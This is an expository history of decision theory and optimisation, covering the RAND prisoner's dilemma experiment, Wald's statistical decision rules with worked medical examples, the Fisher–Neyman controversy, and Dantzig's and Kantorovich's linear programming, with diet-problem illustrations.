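Players sometimes settle into an equilibrium with practice, but *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that this cannot be assumed in general. The theorem concerns continuous, deterministic rules by which players adjust their strategies, and requires only that players already in equilibrium stay there. For some games, no such rule leads to the set of equilibria from every starting point. The theorem does not cover random adjustment. Players who keep jumping to random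 strategies will eventually come close to an equilibrium, but this may take exponentially long.

### A hundred rounds at RAND

Even a game with a single equilibrium can leave its players dissatisfied. In January 1950 the mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood tested Nash's idea at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that worked for the US Air Force. They had two colleagues play the following game 100 times, communicating only through their choices. Each cell gives Row's payoff, then Column's, in pennies.

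| Row's payoff, Column's payoff | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 0.5, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Row defects | 1, −1 | 0, 0.5 |

Defecting is better for Row whatever Column does. If Column cooperates, Row earns 1 penny by defecting and 0.5 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row earns 0 by defecting and loses 1 by cooperating. Defecting is also better for Column whatever Row does. But when both defect, Row earns 0 and Column earns 0.5, and each would have earned half a penny more if both had cooperated.

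Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, saw the payoffs on a blackboard at RAND and, for an audience of psychologists, made up the story that gave the game its name, the *prisoner's dilemma*. In the story, a prosecutor gives each of two prisoners an incentive to confess, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither confessed.

In equilibrium, Row would have earned nothing over the 100 rounds and Column 50 cents. They actually earned 40 and 65 cents. Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* records that Row cooperated 68 times and Column 78 times. These totals and the earnings imply that both cooperated in 60 rounds, Row alone defected in 18, Column alone defected in 8, and both defected in 14. Both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. Row alone defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

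Both players kept notes. Row resented that cooperation paid Column twice as much and defected regularly, and Column usually retaliated in the next round. "The stinker," Column wrote after one defection. If Row disliked earning less than Column, the pennies did not measure Row's utility, and Row may not have been playing the game in the table. A defender of the theory could use this point, but almost any behaviour fits some set of utilities, so it counts as an explanation only if someone measures the utilities separately, for example with the gambles described above.

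Dresher and Flood took the result as evidence against the hypothesis that people tend to choose equilibrium strategies. In *Some Experimental Games*, Flood (1958) proposed adding a "split-the-difference principle" to the theory. Nash disagreed with their reading, and they printed his comments in their report. He argued that the players had been playing "one large multimove game" rather than 100 separate ones. A strategy in the large game is a complete plan that includes a response to everything the other player might do.

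Strictly speaking, this doesn't rescue the prediction, because nobody can punish a defection in round 100, so both players should defect there. Cooperating in round 99 then cannot encourage cooperation in round 100, so both should defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Nash accepted that constant defection was still the only true equilibrium. But he pointed out that it was very nearly an equilibrium for each player to cooperate until the other defected, and then defect for ever. Row's best response to this plan is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which adds half a penny to earnings of 50 cents. Column's best deviation adds one penny to earnings of a dollar. Nash doubted that people could reason back through 100 rounds, and expected them to play roughly as if they didn't know when the game would end.

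When the players don't know which round will be the last, these plans become a true equilibrium if the game is likely enough to continue. Let d be the probability of another round. Row gets 0.5 in every round by cooperating, or 1 now and nothing afterwards by defecting, so cooperating is worthwhile when d is at least 1/2. Column gets 1 in every round by cooperating, or 2 now and 0.5 in each later round by defecting, so d must be at least 2/3, which corresponds to a game that lasts at least three rounds on average. Constant defection remains an equilibrium, so the players again have to choose between equilibria.

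Nash was right that the experiment did not test a single round of the game. His account fits the defections at the end well, but the middle rounds less well. He was struck by how inefficient the two players had been, and added, "One would have thought them more rational." He suggested rotating the players and hiding the results until the end, so that no round could affect another. A single pair of players could not have settled the matter. By 1960 other experimenters had found low levels of cooperation in repeated games, and Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, attributed the conflicting results to differences in technique between economists and psychologists.

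### What RAND took from game theory

RAND had hired mathematicians to study games, hoping to use the results in war planning. *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality* (Weintraub, 2016), a review of recent histories including Paul Erickson's *The World the Game Theorists Made*, describes the mathematicians' work on duels between aircraft and on fighters pursuing bombers. The minimax theorem applies directly to such contests if one side's gain is the other's loss and someone can supply the payoffs.

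The mathematician Warren Weaver, who had directed a wartime panel of applied mathematicians, proposed a single index of the gains and losses from an operation, which he called "military worth". He referred his readers to von Neumann and Morgenstern on utility, but their method derives utilities from one person's choices between gambles. An air force has many commanders, who may disagree about how many bombers a destroyed factory is worth, and the method provides no way to combine their answers.

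Von Neumann and Morgenstern intended game theory as an alternative to the optimisation in the economics of their day, which they thought too narrow to deal with conflict. According to Erickson's history, as Weintraub reports it, mathematicians funded by the armed forces later made the two-person zero-sum game part of optimisation. The mathematics allows this because Row's problem is to maximise a guaranteed payoff. On this account, game theory and optimisation began as separate projects, though the same people were soon working on both.

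By the 1960s RAND's main interest was systems analysis, the comparison of whole military programmes by their costs and effects. The historian Robert Leonard, in a passage that Recht quotes in *The Irrational Decision*, says he repeatedly encountered the opinion that game theory was valuable to this work for its qualitative insight rather than its numerical solutions. It drew analysts' attention to opposing intentions, reciprocation and the credibility of threats.

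The small games in this section suggest why. If the payoff of 2 in the first table were 3, Row should play top with probability 1/3 instead of 0.4, so a planner who cannot measure the payoffs cannot rely on the strategy. The lesson of the prisoner's dilemma is less fragile because it depends only on the order of each player's payoffs. A planner can often judge, without measuring them, that two rivals would each rather arm whatever the other does. The RAND analyst Gene Fisher (1966), in *The Analytical Bases of Systems Analysis*, considered strict optimisation extremely difficult for long-range military decisions. He thought an analyst could do more by showing which variables mattered and how far the results depended on the assumptions.

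## Wald's decision theory: statistics as a game against nature, 1939–1956

The mathematician Abraham Wald applied game theory to statistics, where the only "opponent" is the unknown state of the world. RAND's planners, by contrast, had real opponents but could rarely measure the payoffs. Wald had worked on geometry in Vienna and moved to the United States in 1938, the year Germany annexed Austria. He died in an air crash in India in 1950. *Abraham Wald* (Freeman, 2008), a biographical article by a former student, credits him with two main achievements in statistics over those twelve years: a general theory of statistical decisions and a method for ending an experiment as soon as the evidence is clear enough.

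### One problem behind tests and estimates

In the 1930s statisticians had one theory for testing hypotheses and another for estimating quantities. In a 1939 paper, Wald treated both as choosing a *decision rule*, which is fixed in advance and assigns an action to each possible observation.

Suppose the doctor in the first example can order a test that is positive for 80 per cent of ill patients and 10 per cent of healthy ones. As before, the loss for an ill patient is 20 with treatment and 100 without, and the loss for a healthy patient is 10 with treatment and 0 without. The doctor could treat everyone, treat no one, treat only patients who test positive, or treat only those who test negative.

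Wald judged a rule by its *risk*, which is its average loss in a given state of the world. Knight's "risk" is a different idea. If the patient is ill, a doctor who follows the test treats 80 per cent of the time, so the risk is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 36. If the patient is healthy, the risk is 0.1 × 10 = 1.

| Decision rule | Risk if patient is ill | Risk if patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 100 | 0 |
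| Always treat | 20 | 10 |
| Treat if positive | 36 | 1 |
| Treat if negative | 84 | 9 |

In both columns, the last rule is worse than following the test, so the doctor can discard it without knowing how common the disease is. Wald called a rule *admissible* if no other rule is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) gives a less obvious example. A researcher takes nine measurements with normally distributed errors and must say whether the true value is above or below zero. Using the average is never worse than using the median, and it is better whenever the true value is far enough from zero for a mistake to matter.

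The older theories are special cases of this scheme. If a wrong decision has a loss of 1 and a correct one a loss of 0, the risk of a Neyman–Pearson test is its Type I error rate when the hypothesis is true and its Type II error rate when it is false. If the loss for an estimate is the square of its error, and the estimate is right on average, its risk is its variance, which statisticians of Fisher's school were already trying to make small. Wald also redescribed Fisher's randomised field layouts as decision rules that begin with a random draw.

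The scheme also allows a separate limit on one kind of error, as Neyman and Pearson had wanted. Wald thought this might be sensible when the errors are of completely different kinds, for instance when one causes deaths and the other loses money.

### Stopping when the evidence is clear

Neyman and Pearson's tests fix the number of observations before the experiment starts, which wastes effort if the early results strongly favour one hypothesis. Dodge and Romig had already devised a scheme for factory inspectors to draw a second sample only if the first was inconclusive. In Bengal, P. C. Mahalanobis had used a series of small surveys of the jute crop to plan a large one. Wald worked out a general theory of such sequential methods in 1943 while in a wartime research group at Columbia University, and the US government kept it secret until after the war.

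Suppose a navy fires two kinds of shell, A and B, in pairs and records which does more damage. One kind wins two-thirds of the time, but the navy doesn't know which. In Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, the navy updates a likelihood ratio after each pair. This is the probability of the results so far if A is better, divided by their probability if B is better. The ratio starts at 1. Each win for A doubles it, because (2/3)/(1/3) = 2, and each win for B halves it. If the navy decides to choose A when the ratio reaches 16 and B when it falls to 1/16, it will stop as soon as one kind is four wins ahead.

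The stopping point determines the chance of a mistake. Any sequence of results that ends with A four wins ahead is 16 times as likely if A is better as if B is better. So if e is the chance of choosing A when B is better, the chance of choosing A when A is better is 16e. By symmetry, the chance of choosing B when A is better is also e, so 16e = 1 − e and e = 1/17, or about 5.9 per cent.

The better shell's lead grows by an average of a third of a win per pair, and its average lead at the end is 4 × 16/17 − 4 × 1/17, or about 3.5 wins, so the test takes about 10.6 pairs on average. If the navy fired a fixed number of pairs and chose the shell with more wins, it would need 21 pairs to keep its error rate as low.

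Wald reported in 1945 that sequential tests often saved about 50 per cent of the observations that the best fixed-size test needed. In 1948 he and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. But a single test can run much longer than the average because it has no upper limit, so if the lead keeps changing, the navy may have to fire well over 21 pairs.

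Wald pointed out that when results arrive slowly, as in agriculture, an experiment that took one observation at a time might last so long that its results would be almost worthless. His 1950 book therefore let the experimenter choose at each stage whether to stop, what to observe next and how many observations to take together. It also added the cost of observations to a rule's risk.

### Three criteria, three choices

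For a healthy patient, following the test is better than always treating, but for an ill patient it is worse. Both rules are admissible, so the doctor needs a way to weigh one column of the table against the other.

One way is to use a *prior*, which gives each state a probability before the test result is known. A *Bayes rule* has the lowest average risk under that prior. If one in ten patients with these symptoms is ill, following the test has an average loss of 0.1 × 36 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.5. Never treating averages 10 and always treating averages 11, so following the test is best. Without the test the doctor could do no better than 10, so ordering it is worthwhile if doing so adds less than 5.5 units of loss per patient.

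A doctor who has no prior can use Wald's *minimax* criterion, which is to choose the rule with the smallest worst-case risk. The worst-case risk is 100 for never treating, 36 for following the test and 20 for always treating, so the minimax rule is to always treat. Choosing between rules at random can't improve on this, because every rule has a risk of at least 20 when the patient is ill.

Those 20 units also make the advice questionable. An ill patient loses them even with the right treatment, so no decision can avoid them, yet they make illness the worst case and keep the harm to healthy patients from influencing the choice. The alternative is to look at *regret*, the difference between the loss suffered and the smallest loss possible in that state. For an ill patient, regret is the loss minus 20. Always treating has a regret of 0 if the patient is ill and 10 if healthy, while following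 the test has a regret of 16 if the patient is ill and 1 if healthy.

*Minimax regret* selects the rule with the smallest worst-case regret, which here is a mixture. If the doctor follows the test with probability s and otherwise always treats, the regret is 16s for an ill patient and s + 10(1 − s) = 10 − 9s for a healthy one. Both are 6.4 when s = 0.4, so the doctor treats everyone who tests positive and a random 60 per cent of those who test negative.

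| Decision rule | Average loss if 1 in 10 is ill | Worst risk | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 10 | 100 | 80 |
| Always treat | 11 | 20 | 10 |
| Follow the test | 4.5 | 36 | 16 |
| Follow the test with probability 0.4, otherwise treat | 8.4 | 26.4 | 6.4 |

The American statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1951 for applying minimax to regret. Wald's definitions come close to this, since he described a correct decision as one with zero loss. If every state has such a decision, loss and regret are the same and the two minimax criteria agree. They disagree in the doctor's case because the table includes harm from the disease that treatment can't prevent.

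### Nature as the opponent

In his 1950 book, Wald presents the statistician's problem as a zero-sum game. Nature chooses the state, the statistician chooses a decision rule without knowing the state, and the statistician loses an amount equal to the risk. A prior is then a mixed strategy for nature, and a Bayes rule is a best reply to it.

The game shows how much the three criteria differ. Nature's worst choice for the doctor is the prior that makes the doctor's best average result as bad as possible, which Wald called the *least favourable* prior. If the game is scored in losses, this prior makes every patient ill, and the doctor's best reply is always to treat. If it is scored in regrets, the prior makes 36 per cent of patients ill. Following the test and always treating then have the same average regret, so the doctor can mix them. But in the records only 10 per cent of patients are ill,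 so a doctor who uses either minimax criterion prepares for far more illness than there is.

Freeman notes some disagreement about how much Wald's use of minimax in 1939 owed to von Neumann's 1928 paper. Wald said he recognised the connection with game theory in 1945. Von Neumann's minimax theorem covered only games with finitely many options, but a quantity such as a crop yield can have infinitely many possible values. Wald extended the theory to games with infinitely many options. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949), a paper with the same title as his later book, he proved that minimax rules exist under fairly weak conditions.

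Wald knew the comparison was imperfect. "We can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk, he wrote, but he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did, because the true state is unknown. That is a weak reason when there is some evidence about the state. A doctor who has the hospital's records and still treats everyone more than doubles the average loss, from 4.5 to 11. Minimax makes more sense for a disease that appeared last month, if the doctor wants a guarantee and is willing to accept a higher average loss to get it.

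### The complete class theorem

Wald wrote that in many problems statisticians cannot assume that a prior exists, and that even when one does exist they rarely know it. He studied Bayes rules because they helped him work out which decision rules a statistician can ignore.

A set of rules is a *complete class* if, for every rule outside it, some rule inside it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Wald proved in his complete class theorem that, under fairly general conditions, the Bayes rules and the limits of sequences of Bayes rules form a complete class.

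In the doctor's case, never treating is the Bayes rule if fewer than 1 in 65 patients (about 1.5 per cent) are ill. Following the test is best between 1.5 and 36 per cent, and always treating is best above that. A doctor who tosses a coin to choose between always and never treating has risks of 60 and 5. Following the test has lower risk in both states, so tossing the coin is not a Bayes rule for any prior.

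The theorem also connects Bayes rules with Neyman–Pearson tests. When there are two hypotheses, both compare the likelihood ratio with a cut-off, but the prior and the losses determine the cut-off for a Bayes rule. We can therefore work backwards from a test to a prior. In the earlier example with a strip that turned one of five colours, a 5 per cent limit on treating healthy patients led the doctor to treat on red and orange but not on yellow. The doctor never stated a prior, but with these losses, that rule is best only if between 1.5 and 2.4 per cent of patients are ill.

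Later statisticians who favoured priors took encouragement from this result, but it shows only that a good rule agrees with some prior, not which prior is right or that anyone must believe it. A doctor could use a rule that assumes 2 per cent of patients are ill for one patient and a rule that assumes 50 per cent for a similar patient, and both rules would be admissible. Admissibility is also a weak standard. Never treating anyone is admissible even in an epidemic, because no other rule has a risk of 0 for healthy patients.

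### Fisher's attack and Neyman's reply

Wald adopted Neyman's phrase "inductive behaviour" for the use of a decision rule, and Fisher disliked both the phrase and the idea. In *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction* (1955), Fisher objected to treating significance tests in research as "some kind of acceptance procedure", like those factories use to pass or reject batches of goods. According to *Fisher, Neyman and Pearson Controversy*, he considered Neyman and Pearson's approach valuable for quality control, but not legitimate in exploratory science.

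A manufacturer can estimate what a bad batch will cost, but Fisher argued that nobody can estimate the consequences of a wrong conclusion in pure research, and that they would have no bearing on the strength of the evidence anyway. He also complained that one cannot calculate the probability of a Type II error from the hypothesis under test alone. He mixed these arguments with jibes about Russian five-year plans and American commerce.

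The argument about losses is serious. Suppose a laboratory tests a patient and two hospitals read the result. One uses the original losses and treats when the chance of illness is above 1/9. The other considers the side effects worse and treats only above 1/3. If the laboratory reports only "treat" or "do not treat", it has chosen the losses for both hospitals, whereas reporting the evidence lets each hospital apply its own.

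Wald had already conceded part of this in his 1950 book, where he wrote that a numerical loss may be difficult to set, especially when the decision is to accept or reject a scientific hypothesis. He suggested then giving every wrong decision a loss of 1 and every correct one a loss of 0. He thought this would often be good enough in practice, but it isn't for the doctor. If one patient in ten is ill, never treating is wrong 10 per cent of the time, while following the test is wrong 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 11 per cent of the time. The simplified losses therefore favour never treating, although under the original losses its expected loss is more than twice that of following the test.

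Neyman (1956) replied to Fisher point by point in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*. Fisher had claimed that Wald's book scarcely mentioned the design of experiments, but Neyman counted references to experiments or experimenters on 58 of its 167 pages. He compared Fisher's work on single experiments to tactics and Wald's work on sequences of experiments to strategy.

Neyman agreed that Type II error rates can't be calculated from the tested hypothesis alone. But he argued that scientists designing an experiment usually have some alternatives in mind, and can calculate the error rates once they state them. His best evidence came from Fisher's own field. In trials of several fertilisers at once, Fisher and his colleague Frank Yates tested whether one fertiliser changed the effect of another. If they found no significant interaction, they reported an average effect for each fertiliser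 as though there were none, without calculating how often the test would miss a real one. Neyman had shown in 1935 that, with only three repetitions of each combination, missed interactions could make the results misleading far more often than the significance level suggested.

Neyman traced the idea of a loss function back to the mathematicians Pierre-Simon Laplace and Carl Friedrich Gauss. Gauss had compared measurement to a game of chance in which one can only lose, with each error counting as a loss. This early history rebuts Fisher's jibe about Russians and Americans, but it does not show that a scientist can supply the losses. In the passage Neyman quotes, which Fisher could also have cited in his own support, Gauss says that the loss assigned to an error is partly a matter of discretion. Gauss chose the square of the error because it was simple, and conceded that this was arbitrary,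 though he thought Laplace's choice of the error's absolute size was no less so.

Egon Pearson (1955) also replied, in *Statistical Concepts in Their Relation to Reality*. He denied that Neyman had brought Russian ideas about technology into British statistics, and said that the "original heresy" had been his own.

Neyman had the stronger case on alternative hypotheses, because without them a researcher cannot work out how large an experiment needs to be. But Neyman's reply did not refute Fisher's objection to assigning numerical losses to scientific mistakes. Lehmann (1993), in *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses*, concluded that the two approaches are complementary in their main practical aspects, despite their philosophical differences. That fairly describes how statisticians can build and use tests, but it does not settle whether a test should end in an action.

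### Birnbaum's two readings of "decision"

In 1977 the American statistician Allan Birnbaum distinguished two meanings of "decision" in Neyman and Pearson's theory. On the *behavioural* reading, which Neyman favoured, rejecting a hypothesis means taking an action, and the losses from a wrong action matter. On the *evidential* reading, it means reporting that the data are strong evidence for one hypothesis against another. The mathematics is the same, but on the evidential reading the error rates describe how often such reports will be misleading, and statisticians don't have to assign losses to errors.

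The evidential reading lets a researcher accept Fisher's view of losses and still use Neyman's calculations. The researcher must still make some judgement about consequences, because whether to allow misleading reports 5 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent sensibly depends on what readers are likely to do with the reports. A bare report of "strong evidence" also treats the red and orange strips alike, as Neyman's rule did. The laboratory could instead report the colour and how common it is among ill and among healthy patients, and each doctor could combine that information with a prior and a table of losses.

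## Linear programming and the first computed plans, 1945–1955

Wald's doctor could compare four decision rules in a table, but a planner who must assign 70 people to 70 jobs has 70 × 69 × … × 1 possible assignments, a number with 101 digits. A computer that had checked a billion of them every second since the big bang would have covered only a tiny fraction. The American mathematician George Dantzig used this example to explain why planners before 1947 rarely tried to find the best plan.

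During the Second World War, the armed forces employed scientists and mathematicians on problems of this kind, and the work became known as *operations research*. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, for example, built a model of Allied shipping. Dantzig spent the war at the Pentagon, where he became an expert in planning with desk calculators.

### From ground rules to an objective function

The US military used the word "program" for a schedule of training, supply and deployment. In 1946 two colleagues who wanted to keep Dantzig from leaving for a university job challenged him to mechanise the preparation of these programs. He started from the economist Wassily Leontief's model of the American economy, in which each industry makes one product, using other industries' products in fixed proportions. But the Air Force needed a model that allowed several ways of doing the same thing and could change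 over time.

By late 1946 Dantzig had such a model, but it had no *objective function*, the quantity that an optimisation makes as large or as small as possible. Dantzig (1981) recalled in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming* that the people in charge instead issued "ad hoc ground rules", which narrowed an astronomical number of possible plans to a few. In mid-1947 he replaced the rules with an explicit objective.

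Dantzig complained that planners confused ground rules with goals. In a later memoir, *Linear Programming*, he imagined asking commanders what their goal was, and being told it was to win the war. Pressed to be more explicit, a Navy man would say that the way to win was to build battleships, and an Air Force general would say it was to build bombers.

An objective function only partly solves this problem. Nobody can express "winning the war" as a sum of measurable quantities, so a planner has to use a substitute, such as tons delivered or dollars spent, which is also only a means. But one stated quantity is easier to examine and dispute than dozens of separate rules.

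Dantzig called the explicit objective a novel feature of his model. It was new to Air Force planning, but Neyman and Pearson had already maximised a test's power, subject to a limit on false alarms. Dantzig knew their work well because Neyman had supervised his doctoral thesis, part of which dealt with this problem. A Soviet mathematician had applied the idea to production plans eight years before Dantzig.

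### Kantorovich's plans of 1939

In 1938 the Laboratory of the Plywood Trust, a Soviet government body, asked Leonid Kantorovich how to distribute raw materials to maximise output. According to Econlib, he saw that this meant maximising a linear function subject to many constraints. His *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (1939) treated the plywood problem alongside others about farmland, freight and building materials. Koopmans observed in *A Note About Kantorovich's Paper* (1960) that all of them would now be called linear programming problems.

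Kantorovich assigned each resource a number, which he called a resolving multiplier. He raised the multipliers of scarce resources until it was better to switch to plentiful ones. Van de Panne and Rahnama, in *The First Algorithm for Linear Programming*, show that his procedure is equivalent to Dantzig's with a special rule for choosing each step. Kantorovich had therefore formulated the problem, introduced the multipliers and found a working method before Dantzig, although his problems had a somewhat special form.

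Soviet planners neglected Kantorovich's work, in Dantzig's view for ideological reasons, and Western researchers learned of it only around 1959. *L.V.Kantorovich and Linear Programming* (Vershik, 2007) describes his struggle for recognition. Koopmans strongly defended Kantorovich's priority, and the two shared the 1975 Nobel Prize in economics. *Mathematics and Economics of Leonid Kantorovich* (2011) quotes Dantzig as writing that linear programming might be more advanced if people had appreciated Kantorovich's efforts at the time.

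### The simplex method on a small diet

A *linear programme* maximises or minimises a weighted sum of quantities, subject to limits on other weighted sums of the same quantities. For example, a shopper might want the cheapest mixture of bread and beans that provides enough protein and energy.

| | One loaf of bread | One tin of beans | Daily requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 1 | 2 | 8 |
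| Energy | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Price | 2 | 3 | |

If the shopper buys x loaves and y tins, the problem is to minimise 2x + 3y, subject to x + 2y ≥ 8 and 3x + y ≥ 9, with neither x nor y negative.

On a graph, each requirement is a straight line, and the adequate diets form a region with straight edges. Its corners are nine tins of beans and no bread, two loaves and three tins, and eight loaves and no beans. Cost changes at a constant rate along any straight line, so the shopper can keep moving in the cheaper direction until reaching an edge, and then along the edge to a corner. So one of the corners must be a cheapest diet.

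Dantzig's *simplex method* goes from corner to corner:

1. Start with nine tins, which cost 27. They provide exactly enough energy and 10 units more protein than the shopper needs.
2. Look for an edge along which the cost falls. One loaf has as much energy as three tins, so swapping three tins for a loaf saves 9 − 2 = 7.
3. Follow that edge as far as possible. Each swap loses five units of protein, so the surplus of 10 runs out after two swaps. The shopper now has two loaves and three tins, which cost 27 − 14 = 13.
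4. Check the edges again. Both now lead to more expensive diets, so stop.

The minimum cost is 13. If a diet supplies s more protein and t more energy than required, then s = x + 2y − 8 and t = 3x + y − 9, and its cost can be written as 13 + 1.4s + 0.2t. Neither s nor t can be negative in an adequate diet, so it can't cost less than 13.

### Dual prices

The numbers 1.4 and 0.2 are the *dual prices* of protein and energy. If the protein requirement rises from 8 to 9, the cost of the cheapest diet rises from 13 to 14.4. If the energy requirement rises from 9 to 10 instead, the cost rises to 13.2. The protein price stays at 1.4 until the requirement reaches 18. At that point the shopper buys only beans, and a further unit of protein costs 1.5.

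The prices also show whether another food is worth buying. A piece of cheese with two units of each nutrient is worth 2 × 1.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 3.2 to this shopper, who should not buy it for more. In a problem with many foods, the simplex method uses prices like these to choose which food to add to the diet next.

The dual prices solve a second problem. Suppose a chemist sells protein and energy as pills, at prices u and v per unit, and wants to collect as much as possible from the shopper. The pills that replace a loaf or a tin must not cost more than the food itself. The chemist therefore maximises 8u + 9v, subject to u + 3v ≤ 2 and 2u + v ≤ 3. The best prices are u = 1.4 and v = 0.2, and the chemist collects 13, the same as the cost of the cheapest diet.

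This pairing is called *duality*. Any prices that satisfy the chemist's limits give a lower bound on the cost of an adequate diet. Prices of 1 and 0.3, for example, give a bound of 10.7, so no adequate diet costs less. By the duality theorem, the highest such bound equals the lowest cost whenever both problems have solutions that satisfy their limits.

Neyman–Pearson tests have dual prices as well. The doctor with the coloured test strips treated patients whose strips turned red or orange, which used up the 5 per cent limit on treating healthy patients. Raising the limit to 6 per cent would let the doctor also treat a random fifth of those whose strips turned yellow, and so catch another 5 per cent of the ill. The dual price of the limit is therefore 5, which is the likelihood ratio for yellow. Dantzig had proved in his thesis that such multipliers exist for a general class of these problems,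 and he published one of the thesis results with Wald.

### The meeting of 3 October 1947

Dantzig had expected economists to have a method for solving linear programmes. When he visited Koopmans in June 1947, he found that they did not, so he proposed his own that summer. It moved along the edges of the feasible region, an idea he had at first rejected because it seemed too slow, and he still did not know how well it would work. On 3 October he went to Princeton to consult von Neumann.

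Dantzig began by describing the Air Force problem at length, and von Neumann told him to get to the point. Annoyed, Dantzig wrote the geometry and algebra on the blackboard in under a minute. "Oh that!" said von Neumann, and lectured him on the theory of linear programmes for an hour and a half. Dantzig was astonished, and von Neumann explained that he was not inventing the theory on the spot. He had recently finished his book on games with Morgenstern, and was conjecturing that the two problems were equivalent.

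A game is easy to turn into a linear programme. In the first game with Row and Column, Row played top with probability p and averaged 3p − 1 or 1 − 2p, depending on what Column did. Row's best guarantee is the largest g that satisfies 3p − 1 ≥ g and 1 − 2p ≥ g, with p between 0 and 1. Column's problem is the dual of this one, so the two best values are equal by duality, which is the minimax theorem. Both are 0.2, as before.

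The diet problem can also be turned into a game. The shopper picks a food and an opponent picks a nutrient, each in secret. The shopper then wins, and the opponent loses, the share of the daily requirement for that nutrient that one unit of money spent on the food would provide.

| Payment to the shopper | Opponent picks protein | Opponent picks energy |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper picks bread | 1/16 | 1/6 |
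| Shopper picks beans | 1/12 | 1/27 |

The value of this game is 1/13, because a diet that costs 13 provides 1/13 of each requirement per unit of money. The shopper should pick bread with probability 4/13 and beans with probability 9/13, which are the shares of the food budget spent on each. The opponent should pick protein with probability 11.2/13 and energy with probability 1.8/13, which are the shares of the chemist's income from each. *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem* (Adler, Bullinger and Vazirani, 2024) shows that this kind of construction works whenever the requirements and prices are all positive. Like Wald's statistician, the shopper has no real opponent, but the mathematics is the same as if there were one.

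In 1951 Dantzig published a construction meant to turn any linear programme into a game. Each player has one option for each quantity in the original problem, one for each price in its dual, and one extra. If the extra option has a positive probability in the game's solution, dividing the other probabilities by it solves both programmes. If its probability is zero, the solution may prove that the programme has no optimum, or it may be inconclusive.

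Dantzig recognised this gap himself, but others treated the proof as complete for about fifty years, until Ilan Adler repaired it in 2013. Von Stengel's *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (2022) shows that the gap was substantive, because the assumption Dantzig needed to rule out the bad case is strong enough to prove duality directly, without any game. It also gives a complete proof that starts from the minimax theorem. Von Neumann was right, but the general equivalence is less tidy than his conjecture suggested, because the repairs that use a single game require very large numbers and apply only when the data are rational.

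Dantzig wrote a proof of duality for his Pentagon colleagues in January 1948, but did not publish it because he regarded the result as von Neumann's. The first published proof came from Albert Tucker, who had named the prisoner's dilemma, and his students Harold Kuhn and David Gale.

### Stigler's diet and the nine clerks

To test the simplex method, Dantzig needed a realistic problem. During the war, the economist George Stigler had looked for the cheapest diet that would meet a person's nutritional needs for a year. He knew of no method that would find it exactly, so he devised a clever shortcut and arrived at a cost of $39.93 in 1939 prices. He did not claim this was the minimum, but gave good reasons to think nobody could reduce it much.

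In the autumn of 1947 Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards applied the simplex method to Stigler's data, which covered 77 foods and nine nutritional requirements. Dantzig (1990) recounts in *The Diet Problem* that Laderman divided the foods among nine clerks with hand-operated calculators. They took about 120 man-days to find the optimal diet, which cost $39.69.

The saving was 24 cents a year, or 0.6 per cent, far smaller than the uncertainty Stigler had acknowledged in his data. He pointed out that the vitamin C in 100 grams of apple ranged from 2.0 to 20.8 units, depending on the variety, and that storage and cooking mattered too. The clerks added proof that, on these figures, no cheaper diet existed. They also showed that ordinary office staff could solve a problem of this size by following the method.

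Before this test, Dantzig had asked a government nutritionist for data. She was helpful until she understood what he was trying to do, then referred him to Stigler's article and asked him to leave. A footnote in the article remarked that publicly funded experts had, for reasons best known to themselves, recommended low-cost diets that cost twice as much. Some of those experts may have wanted people to enjoy their food. Stigler's programme did not account for taste or variety, and a corner solution makes this worse because, with nine requirements, there is always a cheapest diet that contains no more than nine of the 77 foods.

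### Five hundred gallons of vinegar

In the early 1950s Dantzig moved to RAND, and his doctor told him to lose weight. He decided to let RAND's IBM 701 computer choose his meals from more than 500 foods, with a limit of 1,500 calories a day. Because the trouble with diets was hunger, he now chose to maximise the feeling of being full instead of minimising cost. He measured fullness by the weight of the food minus the weight of its water.

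Dantzig's wife Anne rang in the late afternoon to ask what to cook. The first solution was odd but conceivable, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's source listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water content, so all its weight counted as filling. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, which dealt with the data error without changing the objective.

The next day's solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day. Dantzig tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig then limited himself to three cubes a day, which he says was how upper bounds on variables in linear programming began.

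On the third day the diet contained two pounds of bran, so Anne limited it. On the fourth, it contained two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead, because molasses and bran had similar nutritional contents. The limit on one food had shifted the excess to its closest substitute. To prevent this, Dantzig would have needed to limit whatever made both foods unacceptable in large amounts, or to find a better measure of fullness than dry weight.

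Anne then gave up on the computer and put her husband on a diet of her own, using the good ideas from its menus. He lost 22 pounds. Each of the computer's menus had been optimal for the problem as Dantzig had written it. A person had to notice what was wrong each time, which was easy because the results were absurd. A diet with somewhat too much salt could have gone unnoticed for months. Misstated objectives in AI systems pose a similar problem.

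### A non-linear world

Dantzig first presented linear programming to a distinguished audience at a meeting of the Econometric Society in Wisconsin. When he finished, the statistician Harold Hotelling stood up, said "But we all know the world is nonlinear," and sat down. Dantzig was still struggling for an answer when von Neumann asked to reply for him. Von Neumann said that Dantzig had stated his axioms carefully, and that people should use the method if, and only if, their application satisfied them.

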